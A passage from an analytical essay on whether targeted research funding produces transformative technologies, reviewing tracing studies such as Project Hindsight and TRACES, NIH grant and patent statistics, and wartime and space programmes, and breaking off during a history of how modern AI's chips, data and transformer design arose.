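Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a molecular factory. Drexler could blame the lack of a coordinated programme, while a follower of Smalley could say that no programme would have helped. The history fits both explanations equally well, so it isn't evidence that dedicated programmes are necessary.

Work that advanced the goal did receive some money. The Foresight Institute itself says only that the "large majority" of the initiative's support was not aimed at the goal. In his 2003 letters Drexler counted protein engineering, computational chemistry and the movement of single atoms with microscopes as progress towards molecular manufacturing, and all of these were active fields. Scientists with other aims were therefore supplying some of the components. But no one was paying on any scale to design a complete system and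 find out which components it still lacked.

Experts also disagreed about what more money would achieve. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy that substantial investment and agreement on a method might produce a transformative version of the technology within a decade. The other three researchers interviewed thought it was further off. Drexler wanted to start with soft machines made of biological molecules and eventually build hard, dry factories. One of the three, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could get from the first to the second, and if he is right, the plan lacks an essential step that no one has identified.

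In his first letter, Drexler likened his studies to physicists' calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. A closer match is Leo Szilard's position in the mid-1930s, when a modest search for a suitable reaction made sense but a Manhattan Project would not have. Likewise, in 2006 there was too little evidence to justify a large nanotechnology engineering programme, but a few laboratories could have tested whether Smalley's list of reliable reactions really was short. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2022 profile by 80,000 Hours, still found relatively little investment in the technology.

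### Three reasons for missing

A programme can miss its goal because a necessary component is unknown, because its managers commit to the wrong method early, or because its funding goes to other work under the same name. More than one of these can affect the same programme.

| Case | Necessary component unknown | Wrong method fixed early | Money went elsewhere under the same name |
|---|---|---|---|
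| Fifth Generation | Yes, a good way to learn from data | Yes, logic programming on special computers | No |
| Strategic Computing | Yes, the same one | Partly, in its reliance on expert systems | Yes, in the later years, to scientific computing |
| Cancer campaign | Yes, the genes that drive cancer | Partly, in the search for viruses | Mostly no |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Possibly | No, since nobody ran a programme | Yes, to chemistry and materials |

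Funding helps least when a necessary component is still unknown, as the five-component model illustrated. The cancer campaign coped with this better than the computing programmes because it lasted long enough to benefit from discoveries made along the way. A programme with a ten-year limit may end before the missing discovery is made.

Committing to one method early is easier to avoid. The Fifth Generation project could have supported rival approaches to AI, as the Manhattan Project supported several methods of making nuclear material. This would have cost more or left less money for each approach. The project might still have failed, because computers in the 1980s were probably too slow for the methods that worked later.

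Money that goes elsewhere can still produce something valuable, as it did with research on nanoscale materials and the faster computers that came out of Strategic Computing. But the shift in spending makes the historical record misleading. Anyone who counted the National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget as spending on molecular factories would conclude that a programme costing more than a billion dollars a year had failed to produce them, when no such programme had existed.

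## Studies that trace innovations back to their sources

Historians of the transistor or the atomic bomb have to choose which earlier discoveries to mention. In the 1960s, two American government agencies tried to replace such choices with counts. Their researchers took a finished innovation, listed the research it had depended on, and classified each piece by why it was done. In principle this tests Bush's claim that practical inventions draw on undirected research, but the two agencies got nearly opposite results.

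### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department conducted the first of these studies. By the mid-1960s it was spending heavily on research, and officials had to answer the suggestion that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) could supply much of what it needed. In July 1965 Harold Brown, the Pentagon research chief whose assignment had started ARPA's work on computers, ordered a large study of the research behind recent weapons. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who ran the study, reported the results in *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969).

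Teams of military and civilian scientists examined 20 systems, including the Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They worked backwards:

1. Compare the system with the older one that did roughly the same job, and pick out the parts that used new science or technology.
2. Ask the engineers who designed each part where the idea came from.
3. Find the person or document they name and ask again, until the trail reaches whoever had the idea first.
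4. Record each new idea, together with the work that tested it, as one "event".
5. Classify the event by type, purpose and source of money.

The teams spent about three months on each system and recorded 710 events. Isenson estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. The teams generally went back no further than 1945, though they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935.

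They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. They divided the science into directed research, which starts with somebody's problem and ends with a report to that person, and undirected research, which starts with an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. In a 1967 article in *Science*, Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the study, counted two events, or 0.3% of the total, as undirected science.

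Most of the other work had a definite purpose. Isenson reported that 61% of all events were aimed at meeting a particular system's requirements. In more than 85% of the technological events, people working on an application had defined the problem before the research began. Results from directed science took a median of nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected work took 20 years or more.

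This is strong evidence that people mostly improve existing machines by working on their known problems. It is weaker evidence about transformative technologies, because the 20 systems were mostly better versions of older weapons. A lighter howitzer with a longer range needed five to seven events, the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II about 50, and one of the new mines more than 100. Almost none of these events made much difference alone. Isenson thought the first atomic bomb would have shown a quite different pattern, because a few very important pieces of physics seemed to account for it.

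Even for these weapons, planners could not say in advance what they would need. The department began developing the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the LANCE missile after receiving mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of LANCE's events, and 60% of Minuteman II's, took place after development began.

Isenson also found that several important scientific contributions came from people who had broken with the recognised experts in their field over which approach would work. They knew what their colleagues were doing and left to find money elsewhere. In at least four cases, the approach the experts had rejected became dominant. He concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding, which a single programme with a single panel of advisers would not provide.

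### TRACES

NSF paid for much of the country's undirected research, so a figure of 0.3% was unwelcome there. It commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology, published as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers chose five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, the ceramic magnets used in computer memory
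- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas

They set no fixed limit on how far back to go, and some of their events date from the 1850s. The history of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, with the most activity in the 1930s. It ends in the early 1950s, when manufacturers began selling computers with ferrite memory.

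About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which scientists did to understand something without special regard to its use. The other events were either "mission-oriented" research, meant for a specific application, or development work. Non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

As with Langmuir's physics at General Electric, a practical project sometimes raised questions that led to non-mission research, and the answers were crucial to the innovation. Such research fits the study's definition of non-mission, but it might not have happened without the project.

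### Why the answers were so different

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly successors to older ones | 5 civilian innovations, all new |
| How far back | About 20 years | More than a century in places |
| Where the count stops | During the development of the finished system | When the innovation first appears |
| Main classes | Science, technology, engineering | Non-mission, mission-oriented, development |
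| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

The usual explanation is the time window. If undirected research takes decades to find a use, a study that looks back only 20 years will miss most of it. The timing data in TRACES make it possible to estimate how much this matters. By 20 years before the innovation, scientists had already done 70% of the non-mission research but only 38% of the mission-oriented research. Suppose there were 100 events:

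1. Seventy are non-mission. Discarding everything more than 20 years old leaves 21 of them.
2. Thirty are of other kinds. If they all follow the timing of mission-oriented research, about 19 remain.
3. Non-mission research is then 21 out of 40, or roughly half.

Development work tends to come late, so the true share would probably be a little lower. But the shorter window only reduces the share from 70% to about half, which is still far above 0.3%, so most of the gap must come from the choice of cases and the definitions.

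The Defense Department's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they didn't count science that both had used. A new radar depends on James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism as much as an old one does, for example, so the equations weren't counted. Isenson wrote that if he had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. He also thought undirected science had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more.

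The cases in TRACES favoured science. All five innovations were new, so they had no predecessors whose science could be subtracted from the count. Two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so their origins in science are unsurprising. TRACES also stopped counting when each innovation first appeared, before engineers had made it cheaper and more reliable, whereas Project Hindsight counted much of that kind of work.

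The studies' definitions also affected their results. A chemist at an electronics company might make a new magnetic material and measure its properties with no particular product in mind. Under the Hindsight rules, this work would count as technology, because that class included developing a material for some function. A TRACES team could have called it non-mission research, because the chemist had no specific application in mind. Each TRACES team classified its own events, using less detailed rules than the Defense Department's.

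Even within Hindsight, people used the word "research" differently. J. H. Brown's *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system* lists 57 events behind that one missile and calls 46 of them research. The final Hindsight report classified only about 64 events as science across all its systems. Brown probably used "research" more loosely, since 24 of the LANCE events concerned solid-state components.

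Finally, both studies counted events without weighting them by importance. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who had worked at NSF, complained that Hindsight gave the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement. Isenson reasonably argued that a single missile needed all of the improvements, because a transistor would be little use in its computer if the other components were still large and leaky. But he conceded that this reasoning fails once an invention spreads to many systems, and the most transformative inventions are the ones that spread furthest.

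### Each sponsor got a useful answer

The Defense Department directly funded 85% of the events, and companies that depended on defence contracts funded another 9%. Yet the department accounted for only about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Isenson took the difference between its share of the spending and its share of the events as a sign that the department had been right to pay for its own research, because nobody else would have supplied what it needed. But the difference is partly due to his looking only at weapons, which few other organisations wanted to develop.

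NSF's TRACES study concluded that undirected research was the main source of innovation. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's Hindsight results in advance. The timing fits this charge, since TRACES came out between Hindsight's interim and final reports, and the choice of only five cases also supports it. But Lane is too generous in calling the Defense Department's work objective analysis, because the office that ran Hindsight managed the research budget that the study defended.

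Politics also affected Hindsight's wording. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, who reassessed both studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), recount that an early draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". NSF and the White House science office objected, and the published version said instead that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

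Pirtle and Moore defend the 20-year window. For each weapon system, the teams found fewer events the further they looked back beyond about five years before development began. If important work had been done just before the window, they argue, the count should have risen towards the cutoff. The count could also have fallen because older work was harder to trace in three months, or because people had forgotten it. Pirtle and Moore accept that memory is a problem, but think the interviews and documents reduced it.

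They suggest that the two studies are compatible, because a new kind of technology may depend heavily on basic science while an established one depends mostly on engineering. This seems right, and the path from fission to the bomb fits it. They also guess that a repeat of Hindsight with a 50-year window would get much the same result, though nobody has tried it. The original took about 40 person-years of work, which they estimate cost roughly $6 million in 2019 money.

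### Heart and lung medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, published a study in *Science* of where advances in heart and lung medicine had come from. They asked doctors to vote on the most important advances of the previous 30 years. The top ten included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. They then worked with about 140 consultants to pick 529 key papers that had made these advances possible.

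Comroe and Dripps classified 62% of the papers as basic research and found that 41% of all the papers had no clinical purpose when the scientists did the work. They called research basic if its goal was to explain how something worked, even if the subjects were patients. Only the 41% figure measures purpose, though people have quoted both in support of undirected research. Since the other 59% of the papers had a clinical purpose, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinical in purpose. Stokes would have put those papers in the same category as Pasteur's work.

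The study was more ambitious than TRACES, and voting was a fairer way to choose the advances than letting the researchers pick them. But the choice of key papers depended on the judgement of the people involved. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and two colleagues tried to apply the method to the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. When they followed citations between papers instead, they estimated that only 2% to 21% of the research behind the advances was basic.

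Grant's team looked at a different field and used a different definition, so this doesn't show that Comroe and Dripps were wrong about the heart and lungs. But if the share can vary tenfold within one study, the difference between 62% and 21% may come more from how the research was classified than from medicine itself.

### Following grants forwards

All these studies begin with a success and look for its causes, so they leave out research that led nowhere. Project Retrosight reduced this problem by starting with the research. Researchers at RAND Europe, a policy institute, and Brunel University examined what had followed from each of 29 grants for work on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. SSTI, an American organisation that reports on innovation policy, summarises the results.

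The researchers separated academic effects, such as new knowledge and trained scientists, from wider effects on health, policy and the economy. Over 15 to 20 years, basic research had more academic impact than clinical research but less impact on society. Projects that produced a lot of knowledge were not more likely to have a large wider impact. A minority of the projects accounted for most of the economic benefits.

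The finding favours research with a practical aim, but the time window matters here too. According to TRACES, only 30% of the non-mission research behind its five innovations was less than 20 years old when the innovation appeared, compared with 62% of the mission-oriented research. After 20 years, the practical research would therefore have looked well ahead, even though both kinds were eventually useful. Steven Wooding, who led Retrosight, allowed for this by recommending clinical research to funders who want to help patients within 15 to 20 years and basic research to those who want to build knowledge over the longer term. His study could not show whether the basic projects would catch up.

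Retrosight's 29 grants are also too few to measure how often rare successes occur. If one basic project in 100 leads to a major treatment, a sample of 29 basic projects has a 75% chance of containing none. Retrosight's chance of containing none would be higher, because only some of its projects were basic. Missing rare successes matters because a few projects produced most of the economic benefit.

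### What would have happened otherwise

Tracing can establish that an innovation used particular research, who paid for that research, and how much time passed before the result was used. This is enough to reject the claims that innovations come only from targeted research or only from undirected research. Undirected research contributed to the electron microscope, and people working on stated problems produced most of the improvements in American weapons. Larger collections of data, such as links from patents to scientific papers, can make the sample less selective.

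But an innovation may not have needed everything it used. A trace of the ARPANET would rightly include Baran's work, but the network might have looked much the same without it, because Davies's proposal was also available. Without some other event, the network might have been delayed by years. The trace would count each as one event, because the people doing the tracing can record what engineers did but not what they would have done instead.

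The counts also don't show which kind of research gives the best return. Isenson suggested that if a department wanted knowledge only for weapons, its science budget might be about 10% of its budget for weapons technology, roughly in line with their shares of events and their costs. This estimate would be sound only if failures were as common and as expensive in science as in weapons technology, but Isenson had studied only successes.

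By his own figures, the median scientific event cost the department about $60,000 and the median technological one about $45,000. At those prices, all 710 events would have cost a little over $30 million, or about 0.3% of the $10 billion it had spent. The true cost was higher, because some events were very expensive and the teams missed at least half of the relevant work. Still, most of the money evidently went on other systems, on research whose use came later, or on ideas that failed. Hindsight's data don't show how much went on each.

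Undirected research also contributed in ways that no one recorded as events. More than 90% of the contributors Isenson had information about held degrees in science or engineering, and he thought training such people was one of the main benefits of university research. Scientists also developed precise instruments that engineers later used, and supplied the information in the handbooks engineers consulted. If a government stopped funding undirected research, its next missile might change little, but it might later lack enough people to design new ones.

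Retrosight did include less successful projects, but it also can't show what would have happened without the grants. The funded scientists might have done the same work with other money, or achieved no more than applicants who were refused. To find out, researchers would have to compare the funded projects with similar ones that were turned down.

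## Statistics on grants, patents and large public programmes

Much of the statistical evidence on targeting comes from medicine because of the records kept by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. The NIH lists the papers that came out of each grant. It also keeps records of both the applications it funds and those it rejects, but shows the rejected ones only to selected researchers.

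NIH officials have long doubted that they could steer research. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the agency's new grants programme in 1946, thought that the side lines of an investigation often led to more important findings than its main line. Disease campaigners have generally assumed that funding research on a disease will mostly produce advances against that disease. Until 2008 neither view was easy to check, because the NIH had no standard way of recording what each grant was about.

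### How often papers leave the subject of the grant

The NIH now labels its grants with categories from an official list of nearly 300 diseases, conditions and research areas. The average grant in Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, had about six. Papers have no such labels, so the researchers supplied them:

1. They trained a program on the abstracts of grants and the labels that the NIH had given them.
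2. They tested it on a tenth of the abstracts, which they had held back.
3. They ran it on the abstracts of papers that came out of grants awarded from 2008 to 2016.
4. They counted a paper's label as unexpected if the grant did not have it.

The sample covered 90,962 grants worth $94.1 billion, and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected label. On average, 40% of a paper's labels were unexpected. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers also merged the list into 32 groups. This lowered the two figures to 58% and 33%.

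In the same data, only 13% of papers, or 11% after merging, had no label in common with their grant. Most papers therefore covered both an area their grant targeted and another area. The 70% figure is high partly because a paper with several labels has more chances of having an unexpected one. If each label independently had a one-in-five chance of being unexpected, about two-thirds of papers with five labels would have at least one unexpected label.

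The program's errors also account for some of the apparent straying. Aslan and colleagues corrected for them by randomly removing unexpected labels, according to how often the program assigned each label wrongly. This lowered the 70% to 66% and the 58% to 55%. The correction assumes the program is as accurate on papers as on grant abstracts, which may be optimistic, since scientists write the two for different readers. Two experts also classified 38 pairs by hand, using a different list of diseases. For 33 of the pairs, they agreed with the program about whether the paper had strayed.

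Two related studies looked at particular diseases. In *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) examined 337,573 pairs for four diseases and found that most crossed from one disease to another, though the pattern varied between "rich" and "poor" diseases. They concluded that more money for neglected diseases is necessary but may not be enough to bring research into line with health needs. Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2024) studied HIV funding. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn summarises all three studies as showing that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half of the time.

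"Advances" is too strong a word for these results, because the studies counted papers, and a paper that mentions a second disease may not help patients who have that disease. The three studies also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from separate teams would be.

### Why targeted calls strayed slightly more

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for narrower areas. These targeted calls grew from 5% of NIH grant funding in 1985 to 33% in 2015. If targeting works, papers funded through these calls should stay closer to the intended subject.

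Aslan and colleagues found that papers from targeted calls were 4.4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected label, after allowing for differences such as a grant's size, its number of labels and the time until publication. Part of the gap reflects the type of grant. Targeted calls often pay for large cooperative projects, whose papers had unexpected labels more often in general. Allowing for the type of grant reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Among the NIH's standard research grants alone, it was 3.5 points.

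The content of the calls may explain the rest. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond to them. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. The calls rarely name a single topic. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, for example, the NIH requested a vaccine in a call that also covered other emerging viruses and many drug-resistant bacteria. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used such calls partly for high-risk science that might do badly in ordinary review. High-risk research ought to produce more surprises.

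Scientists may also adjust a proposal to suit a call and then continue much the same work as before. This would look the same in the data as a real change in their research, because the program compares only texts.

The correlation is small, but it counts against the idea that targeting suppresses unexpected findings. It is weaker evidence about programmes meant to deliver a specific result, as the Manhattan Project was meant to deliver a bomb, because a request for applications specifies only a subject.

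Evidence for the older belief that basic research produces more unexpected results was mixed. The share of unexpected labels was 3 to 4 percentage points lower in grants that addressed a disease. Clinical grants were more likely to produce a paper with at least one unexpected label, but their papers had a slightly smaller share of such labels. All these differences are small compared with the average of 40%.

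### What makes researchers change direction

Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists in several countries to find out what happens between receiving a grant and publishing a paper. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, and several said some of their luck came from failed experiments. Others described collaborations in which a chance meeting or a colleague's data had started a new line of work. Many who had changed course could do so because their funding gave them some protected freedom. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

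Some of the changes came from reassignment rather than discovery. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions moved them to COVID. The resulting COVID papers would count as unexpected under the malaria grant, even though the research was deliberately targeted. The grant statistics cannot separate such papers from those that came from unexpected laboratory findings, so they probably overstate how much medical research is a byproduct.

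Interviews with 21 people show what kinds of causes exist, but not how common each is. People also enjoy telling stories about luck. Coburn suggests a better test, in which funders give some researchers ordinary grants, encourage others to follow their findings wherever they lead, and compare the results.

### From grants to patents

Patents are a step closer to technology than papers are. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat) traced 365,380 NIH grants, nearly all of those awarded between 1980 and 2007. The funded scientists acknowledged 8.4% of these grants in patents of their own, and 31% of the grants led to a paper that a company's patent later cited. Only 5% led to a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug.

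Li and colleagues then compared more and less practical research in several ways:

- **Disease.** Companies' patents cited work from 35% of the grants that addressed a disease, and from 30% of the others.
- **Patients.** Research on people and other research led to patents at almost identical rates.
- **Targeted calls.** Grants from these calls did about as well as projects that scientists had proposed, with slightly more links to approved drugs.
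- **Organisms.** Among grants that didn't address a disease, studies of simple organisms were almost as likely to lead to patents as studies of more complex ones.

Research that did not address a disease seemed to take longer to reach drug patents, but it kept gaining links to them after disease-related research had levelled off. As with Retrosight, a comparison that stopped too early would favour the practical research.

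These results suggest that purpose makes little difference to whether medical research gets used. But even the "basic" grants came from an agency whose mission is health, so the sample includes nothing as far from medicine as research on black holes. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because patent applicants cite papers partly for legal reasons and may not have learned anything from them.

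*Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, describes a study he did with three colleagues of drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. They asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller, using reviewers' scores to identify the grants that would not have been funded. About 51% of the drugs had a patent that cited at least one paper from those grants, but only about 12% had a quarter of their cited papers come from them. Some of the drugs whose patents cited this research would presumably have been developed without it, but the citations can't show which.

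Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked beyond medicine in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), measuring how many citations separated each of 4.8 million American patents from the nearest of 32 million papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, one that cites that patent but no paper is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61% of patents connected to a paper, directly or through other patents, and that 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent. The usual distance was two to four steps. Patents and papers only one step apart tended to have more influence in their own fields than more distant ones.

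These figures support Bush's idea that invention draws on a stock of science, and they cover far more cases than TRACES did. But long chains are easy to find in a dense network of citations, and, as in the tracing studies, a link doesn't show that the inventor needed the science. Ahmadpoor and Jones also didn't sort the papers by purpose, so a connected paper could have come from either a weapons project or curiosity-driven research.

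### Luck at the funding line

Counting links between grants and patents doesn't show whether the funding caused the patents, because the NIH might give more to fields that are already about to produce them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using a quirk in how the agency chooses grants.

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of them responsible for a disease or a part of the body. Separate panels, each expert in one scientific topic, score the applications. An institute then funds its applications in order of score until its money runs out. An application that just misses the cut is much like one that just makes it. The method works as follows:

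1. Define a research area as one institute, one scientific panel and one year. Cancer research that the panel on cell signalling reviewed in 1990 would be an example. The study had 14,085 such areas.
2. Take the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off.
3. If luck alone decided which of these succeeded, every area should win about half of its applications in this group. Calculate how much money that would bring.
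4. Subtract this from what the area actually got. The difference is a windfall.
5. See whether areas with bigger windfalls led to more company patents in later years.

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the windfalls came by chance, and found that an area that received one in a given year was no more likely to get extra money the year before or after.

An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. This is a net figure because it includes all patents in related areas, so any cuts companies made to their own research in response to the public money would have lowered it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 5.3 patents.

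About half of the new patents concerned a different disease from the one whose institute had paid. The share depends somewhat on the method:

| Source of the extra $10 million | Patents for the same disease | Patents for other diseases | Share for other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfalls at the cut-off | 1.4 | 2.2 | 61% |
| All differences in funding, with controls | 2.7 | 2.3 | 46% |

(The researchers estimated each effect separately, so the numbers in a row do not add up to the overall effect.)

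Azoulay and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a National Cancer Institute grant for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which could also help researchers who study ageing or tissue regrowth. Earlier studies looked for benefits only within the disease that a grant was for, and would have missed about half of the benefits.

This is the best evidence that spillovers are large, because the money was allocated almost at random and the patents belonged to companies with their own reasons to invest. The result shows that an institute can't keep the benefits of its research within its own disease. Nelson gave the same kind of reason for thinking that companies would do too little basic research. But the result doesn't show that half of the patents were byproducts. Most NIH money goes to basic research, and the frog biologists may never have had cancer in mind, even though the cancer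 institute paid them. In such cases the research was targeted in little more than name.

Azoulay and colleagues also roughly estimated that each dollar of NIH funding led to $2.34 in drug sales. They declined to call this a rate of return because sales are a poor measure of health and the calculation depends on several guesses.

### Paying scientists to change topic

Myers used the NIH's targeted calls to estimate what it costs to get scientists to work on a targeted programme. A text-matching program scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. Because the money on offer also varied, Myers could estimate how much more funding it took to attract scientists whose work was further from the call's topic, while allowing for how many rivals were likely to apply.

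The similarity between a call's topic and a scientist's work affected applications far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have had to offer about four times as much expected funding to get a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

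One standard deviation is a small change of topic. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. A vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV would be roughly one standard deviation further away. Most people outside the field would say all three were the same kind of work.

Scientists have good reasons to resist moving to new research topics. One piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and knowledge of one virus is only partly useful for studying another. Scientists also have preferences about what they work on.

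Even so, Myers concluded that targeted calls might be worth the expense, because the scientists who won them were more productive. Aslan and colleagues cite a threefold gap in publications. Sampat adds that the gap disappears after accounting for who the scientists were and what field they worked in, so the calls apparently attracted people who would have published a lot anyway. If so, a funder gets good value from a targeted call, but society gains only if the new topic is better than what those people would otherwise have studied.

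These estimates suggest that timing and recruitment matter for a large programme. A programme is much cheaper if many scientists are already working in related fields, as nuclear physicists were in 1942. One that starts before such a community exists must either pay heavily to attract scientists from other fields or train newcomers. But Myers measured small shifts in research topic in ordinary times, and estimates based on grant applications cannot account for the wartime motives of people who left their laboratories for the Manhattan Project.

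An article from VoxEU argues that when the US government spends more on a disease, other funders spend less. Brazil's government, for example, puts less research money into HIV than into dengue, although HIV causes more illness and death there. The article suggests this may be because the United States already pays for so much HIV research. An official at the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical charity, said the fund closed its own programmes in translational science when the NIH opened some. A new programme may therefore increase total research spending on its target by less than the programme's budget. This is consistent with the finding that company patents rose with NIH funding, because charities and foreign governments look for research that lacks funding, while companies look for profitable products.

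### Wartime contracts and the space race

The Second World War is a better guide than individual grants, which are small, to what happens when a government organises thousands of people around a goal. Sampat describes how the wartime Committee on Medical Research worked with the military to choose urgent problems. It then coordinated the laboratories, shared results between them, and paid for clinical trials and manufacturing as well as research. Its successes included mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. After the war, the NIH inherited 46 of the committee's contracts but gave up most of the central direction.

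The committee was part of Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development. Daniel Gross and Sampat studied the whole office in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They compared combinations of American county and technology field in which the office had paid for a lot of invention with those in which it had paid for little. The heavily funded combinations gained more high-technology companies and jobs. They also produced more patents after the war, a difference that lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields that the office had supported.

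The office wanted to win the war and had no plan to create regional industries, so the lasting growth was a byproduct. The size of the effect is harder to estimate because wartime contracts went largely to places that already had strong laboratories. Comparing each place with its own past reduces this problem, but Cold War money later went to many of the same places and fields and may account for some of the growth.

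Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley examined the space race in *Moonshot* (2025). NASA did not award its contracts at random either, so they used declassified American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology. The United States had a reason to spend more where the Soviets seemed strong, and that reason was unrelated to the prospects of the places that got the money. Kantor and Whalley found that NASA's research contracts raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but the gains were about the same size as those from other kinds of government spending.

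That last result weakens the argument that spin-offs justify Moon landings. If Apollo's research had greatly improved manufacturing in general, spending on the programme should have raised growth more than ordinary spending of the same size. However, the study covers only manufacturing, so it would miss most of the value of weather satellites or better software.

Both studies measure the side effects of programmes that achieved their main aims. Neither estimates when penicillin or space rockets would have arrived without the programmes, so they don't test the speed claim. There is little other statistical work. Sampat lists the campaign against cancer and a programme to build an artificial heart among the large targeted efforts that economists have hardly studied. He has co-written many of the studies of NIH funding, so his opinion that there is little evidence on targeting deserves some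 weight.

### Small surprises and rare breakthroughs

Very small surprises and large ones are counted alike in these statistics. If a scientist with a breast cancer grant publishes a paper that the program also labels "genetics", the paper counts as unexpected, and so would the discovery that a failed tuberculosis drug relieves depression. The first kind of event is surely far more common. Aslan and colleagues also point out that a change that looks unexpected in the text may not have surprised the scientists.

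If important findings came mainly from research that had moved away from its original subject, the most-cited papers should have moved further than the rest. But the main figures changed by no more than 1.4% among the top 10%, 5% and 1% of papers by citations. This is weak evidence against the idea that important findings are mostly byproducts. The test is only partial, because the most-cited 1% still includes thousands of papers, and hardly any of them will lead to a transformative technology.

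Statistics are less informative about rarer outcomes. Azoulay and colleagues could estimate the effect of funding on patents in general, though not very precisely. For the main patents on marketed drugs, they had only 270 patents from 25 years of grants, and the margin of error was larger than the estimated effect. General-purpose technologies such as electricity are much rarer than new drugs.

As a made-up example, suppose one in 100,000 grants for undirected research leads to a transformative technology, and one in 200,000 grants for targeted research does. Li and colleagues' sample has roughly 180,000 grants of each kind, so the undirected grants would produce 1.8 such technologies on average and the targeted grants 0.9. By chance alone, the targeted grants would produce at least as many about 41% of the time, so even a sample of almost every medical grant the NIH awarded in 28 years would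 be too small to reveal a twofold difference.

Averages can also hide a difference in the spread of results. Sampat reviews a comparison of NIH-funded scientists with similar ones supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute funds people instead of projects, gives them longer before they must apply again, and lets them change course. Its scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more flops. The extra flops may be worth accepting for someone hoping for a single transformative result. The institute also gives its scientists detailed feedback, so their freedom may not fully explain the difference.

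## Observation of artificial intelligence: what was aimed at and what was not

Records of medical grants contain too few transformative technologies to show where such technologies come from. Artificial intelligence may be becoming one, and its developers have recorded much of what they wanted and when. That makes it the most direct test so far, though it is a single case and still unfinished.

### Where the parts came from

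Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs made of simple units with adjustable connections. Engineers train a network by running it on examples and nudging the connections until its answers improve. Researchers had the basic method by the 1980s, but for a long time they lacked the chips and the data to make it work well.

The chips were first developed for video games. A graphics chip works out the colours of millions of pixels by doing the same arithmetic on many of them at once. Running a neural network takes very similar arithmetic, because it mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software, intended mainly for scientists and engineers, that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network on two gaming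 cards and entered it in ImageNet, a contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

The training text came from people writing for other people. The AI company OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. OpenAI used the votes to filter pages for quality, which the voters did not know.

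The design behind today's language models came from machine translation. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of chips that can do many sums at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which handles all the words together:

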